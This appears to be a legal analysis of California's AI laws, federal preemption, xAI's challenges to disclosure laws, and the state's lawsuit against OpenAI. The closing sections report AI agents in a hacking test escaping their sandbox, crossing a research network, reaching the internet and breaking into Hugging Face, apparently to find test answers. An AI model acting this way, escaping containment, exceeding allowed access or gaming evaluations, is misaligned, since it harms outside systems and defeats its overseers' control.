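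The sum is also likely to shrink. Broadband Breakfast reported one estimate that NTIA's new round of construction could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion nationally, and the agency won't decide on other uses for the money until it has a better idea of that cost. The schedule could run to about June 2027.

Losing even the full $1.8 billion would give California only a weak claim of compulsion. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report* (2026) puts federal funding at $168 billion, or 34% of the state budget, so the broadband money is less than 0.4% of the budget. South Dakota lost a similar share in *Dole*. California would have a serious compulsion argument only if many agencies attached AI conditions to their grants at once.

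Bonta's office kept winning funding cases in 2026. In January it won a temporary order within a day of suing over a freeze on more than $10 billion in childcare and family assistance for California and four other states. The report also records a setback on teacher-training grants, where the Supreme Court let the administration keep the money on hold because the administration was likely to win on jurisdiction. A strong claim about grant conditions can therefore still fail if the state files it in the wrong court.

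### Testing SB 53's safety framework

*5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists SB 53 first among the state laws the order could affect. Suppose a large developer trains a frontier model in Texas, sells access to it nationwide, and refuses to publish the framework California requires. Bonta could sue for a penalty, and the developer, backed by the task force, could argue that federal law overrides the requirement.

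The order gives the developer no defense. The FTC's theory, the next weakest part of the federal case, doesn't help much either, because the developer would have to show that an accurate public document deceives its customers.

An FCC disclosure standard would better support a preemption argument, because it would cover the same subject as SB 53 and could set conflicting requirements. But no such standard exists, and the developer would first have to persuade a court that Congress gave a communications regulator power over AI safety reports.

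The developer's best argument on these grounds is the Commerce Clause. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by computing power, regardless of location, and the framework covers decisions that staff make in Texas. California can penalize the company for departing from its published framework, so the state is to some degree policing conduct in Texas. The company can't limit the framework to California users, as a farmer might set aside some pigs for the California market. The burden on interstate commerce would be much easier to prove if several states demanded frameworks with incompatible contents.

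The challenge would probably still lose. The developer sells to Californians, who would be among the victims of a catastrophe, and it largely chooses which safety measures to promise. Writing and updating a document should also cost a company of that size far less than rebuilding barns cost the pork industry. California would have a weaker case against a developer that had trained a model elsewhere and never offered it in the state. The separate First Amendment objection to compelled disclosure may be a greater threat to SB 53.

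### If Congress passed a preemption law

A federal statute would defeat most of California's arguments. Congress can regulate the AI industry under its commerce power, so it could displace SB 53 whether or not that law burdens other states. Congress could also give the FCC or another agency authority it now lacks, and attach clear AI conditions to future grants.

Congress would still face a constitutional limit. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order states not to pass laws. A preemption statute has to regulate private parties, for instance by giving companies duties or a right to operate free of state rules, so a bare ban on state AI laws might be vulnerable. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, called the Great American AI Act, would be less vulnerable because it puts federal duties on developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption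 of state laws* (2026) noted that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Bonta would then be arguing about the statute's wording. Under the House draft, the state would probably lose SB 53's safety framework because it would count as a rule on model development. The duty to report incidents involving a model already in use might survive as a rule on "post-deployment activities". Bonta could still use California's general consumer protection law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly" and that courts should resolve ambiguity in favor of the states.

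Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would preempt only state laws that conflict with its own provisions, which could leave parts of SB 53 in force. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under that bill, California would lose some of its power to regulate AI, but companies would face a stronger restriction than any in SB 53, which doesn't let the state stop a release.

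## The lawsuits filed and Bonta's enforcement of state law

As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have sued over the order, and the task force does not appear to have sued California over any AI law. No agency has yet taken the "action" Bonta was waiting for. A private company brought the main court case over a California AI law.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Bonta on 29 December 2025 to stop him from enforcing AB 2013. That was 18 days after Trump signed the order and three days before AB 2013 took effect. But *X.AI v. Bonta* doesn't depend on the order. xAI relies on the Constitution's protections for speech, property and due process, and could have brought the same claims if Trump had signed nothing.

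### xAI's case against the training data law

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints the list from the court's ruling. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing may find a source to check in the summary, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

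AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. LawAI, a legal think tank, expects Bonta to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, California's general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. When LawAI analyzed the case, he had not issued guidance on the law or enforced it against anyone.

In January 2026 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three claims:

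- **Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. xAI argues that its choice of training data is a trade secret, which loses its value once competitors can read about it, and that California offers no compensation.
- **Compelled speech.** xAI argues that the law dictates what it must say about its models and favors a viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost never allows.
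- **Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset" or say how detailed a summary must be, so xAI argues that companies will have to disclose too much in order to be safe.

The trade-secret claim has some support in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court treated a pesticide company's confidential data as property. But the Court found no taking of data that Monsanto had submitted knowing the government might disclose it. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, so xAI will have trouble arguing that it expected secrecy for datasets it assembled after that.

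### Why the judge refused to block the law

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for the Los Angeles region, denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had not shown, as an injunction requires, that it was likely to win on any of the three claims.

The outcome of a compelled-speech case depends heavily on how closely the court examines the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say, and few laws survive it. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, which is easier for states to pass, lets them require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial"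 information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because people can use the summaries to compare AI models before choosing one. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to expose bias in training data and so influence what models say. It quoted a legislative analysis that referred to data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal found that the words came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself is meant to control a model's outputs. That finding would also make it hard for the task force to attack AB 2013 as a law that alters truthful outputs.

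Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two commercial-speech tests. He was inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Still, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that California demands more than it needs. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* also notes that Bernal refused emergency relief but did not declare the law constitutional.

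Requiring less detail weakens xAI's complaint about lost secrets, but it also makes it harder for California to show that consumers benefit.

On vagueness, Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and that the 12 topics make "high-level summary" much clearer. He also declined to decide whether the law covers systems licensed from other developers, because xAI had not alleged that it had any. The trade-secret claim also failed at this stage, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case by an advocacy group that supports the law. CAIDP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures under AB 2013, so compliance is at least possible, but their disclosures can't show whether xAI's would reveal a trade secret.

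### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California. Bonta's office filed its brief on 15 July, arguing that AB 2013 makes developers provide facts that help consumers choose between models. "That is classic commercial speech," he told the court, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as reported in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

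A week later, outside groups filed briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute's brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), also argued for a relaxed standard. Its support for a compelled-disclosure law is notable because it is a free-speech organization.

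xAI argued its appeal on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Even if xAI loses, it can continue the case before Bernal and try to produce the evidence he found missing.

The US Justice Department does not appear to have filed a brief, despite the order's objection to compelled disclosure. One possible reason is that the First Amendment also limits federal disclosure rules, so a sweeping win for xAI could put any FCC disclosure standard at risk. It could also threaten the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan House bill that would have the FTC set training-data disclosure rules.

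### What the speech argument means for SB 53

SB 53 also makes companies publish information, but more of it consists of judgments. The intended uses and restrictions in a transparency report are facts about a product, so Bernal's reasoning would fit them well. The requirements to publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are harder to defend, because a company has to explain what might go wrong with its models and how seriously it takes the danger.

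California has lost cases over disclosures of that kind. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a state law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other contentious subjects. It also blocked a requirement that online businesses report on the risks their products pose to children, reasoning that this forced companies to "opine on and mitigate" the risk of harmful content. Both times, the court applied strict scrutiny because it did not consider the reports commercial speech. A developer challenging SB 53 would argue that the state is likewise making it opine on catastrophic risk, using the legislature's definition of catastrophe.

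California would have good answers. The child-safety reports required companies to judge other people's speech, whereas SB 53 requires them to report on the dangers of their own products. The court also suggested in the social media case that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. SB 53's framework partly discloses the developer's own policies, but the law also dictates which subjects the framework must cover.

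Scientific disagreement could also make SB 53 harder to defend in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down required cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risks from AI, but SB 53 does not require developers to warn that their models are dangerous. A developer can publish its view that the risk is low, as long as the statement isn't false or misleading.

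A recent climate case may be a better guide than AB 2013. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The parties had argued over whether the laws compelled speech and whether the disclosures were commercial, factual and uncontroversial, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). An AI developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is more like a financial-risk report than a figure for a factory's emissions.

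SB 53's requirement to publish risk assessments is therefore probably more vulnerable to legal challenge than anything in AB 2013. If a court struck down that requirement, the rest of the law could survive. The whistleblower protections do not require companies to publish anything, and confidential incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services should be easier to defend than public statements.

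xAI did not challenge SB 53 in this case. Its motion cites a frontier AI framework that it published on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013 and two days before SB 53 took effect.

### The federal case in Colorado

The administration did join xAI's challenge to a Colorado law. On 9 April 2026 the company sued to block SB 24-205, which would have required developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. The US Justice Department intervened on 24 April, the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law* (2026).

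The federal lawyers brought their own claim under the Equal Protection Clause, which limits when a state may treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. They argued that Colorado's law compelled and authorized such discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Their theory is that a company worried about unequal results will adjust its system to favor some groups over others. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant US attorney general, called laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" illegal, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

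Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI was to file its motion after Weiser finished writing rules under the law. By mid-July Colorado had repealed the law, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the federal claim, so the administration got the result it wanted without winning a precedent. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to the repeal, because before xAI sued, legislators had already postponed the law once.

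The equal protection claim would be of little use against SB 53 or AB 2013. Neither law classifies people by race or sex or tells companies to equalize results between groups. SB 53 sorts developers by computing power and revenue. If the task force wanted to repeat the Colorado argument in California, the state's civil rights regulations on automated hiring tools would be a more natural target.

Colorado shows how the task force could get involved in California with fairly little effort. It could wait for a developer to sue over SB 53 and then intervene, relying on the company for evidence that the law is burdensome and exposes its secrets. Bonta's office would face both the developer and the task force in one case.

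### Bonta's suit against OpenAI

While xAI was fighting California's disclosure law, Bonta was investigating OpenAI over an incident that SB 53 had apparently not required the company to report. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in what was meant to be an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, moved through OpenAI's research network, and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently because they inferred that it might hold the test answers.

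KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 requires companies to report incidents only if they injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is slightly too simple. SB 53 also covers some deception of developers, and it excludes only tests designed to provoke that deception, while OpenAI's test was about hacking. But someone would also have to show that any deception materially increased catastrophic risk, so KQED is probably right that the law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident.

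Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. He sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on Monday, 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's online press release is dated Sunday, 15 November, but news reports agree on the 16th. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its for-profit, OpenAI Group PBC.

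In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. He rejects the idea that "rogue" AI was to blame. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

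Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

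OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fact that other labs have the same problem is a weak defense to a claim that OpenAI misled people about how well it was handling its own, but it may matter more to whether OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable.

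### Why the suit relies on older laws

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance law but not SB 53, and the news reports on the suit do not mention an SB 53 claim. This is a little surprising because Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and making misleading statements about safety, which is close to the conduct that SB 53 penalizes. He could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, including violations of other statutes.

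The older laws give him more useful remedies. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up the profits from them, and remove the danger to the public. Under SB 53's enforcement provisions, he could seek only a financial penalty. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could be modest, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

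The deception claim is fairly conventional, since the court can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did. The nuisance claim is more ambitious because a public nuisance has to interfere with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people, and the best-documented victim is one company. Bonta will probably need to show that OpenAI's testing still threatens other systems connected to the internet. California courts have accepted broad nuisance theories before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held former lead paint manufacturers responsible for hazards in old houses.

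Relying on general laws also makes the case harder for the federal government to preempt, since even the Obernolte–Trahan draft would leave such laws in force. OpenAI could still argue that a court order controlling how it tests models amounts to state regulation of AI development, whatever statute Bonta cites. That argument would be stronger if Congress passed the draft, and stronger still if the judge prescribed detailed safety measures.

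By early December, the federal government had apparently not publicly objected to the suit, and the task force had apparently not intervened. If it did, it would have to defend a company accused of letting its AI agents attack another American business, unlike in Colorado.
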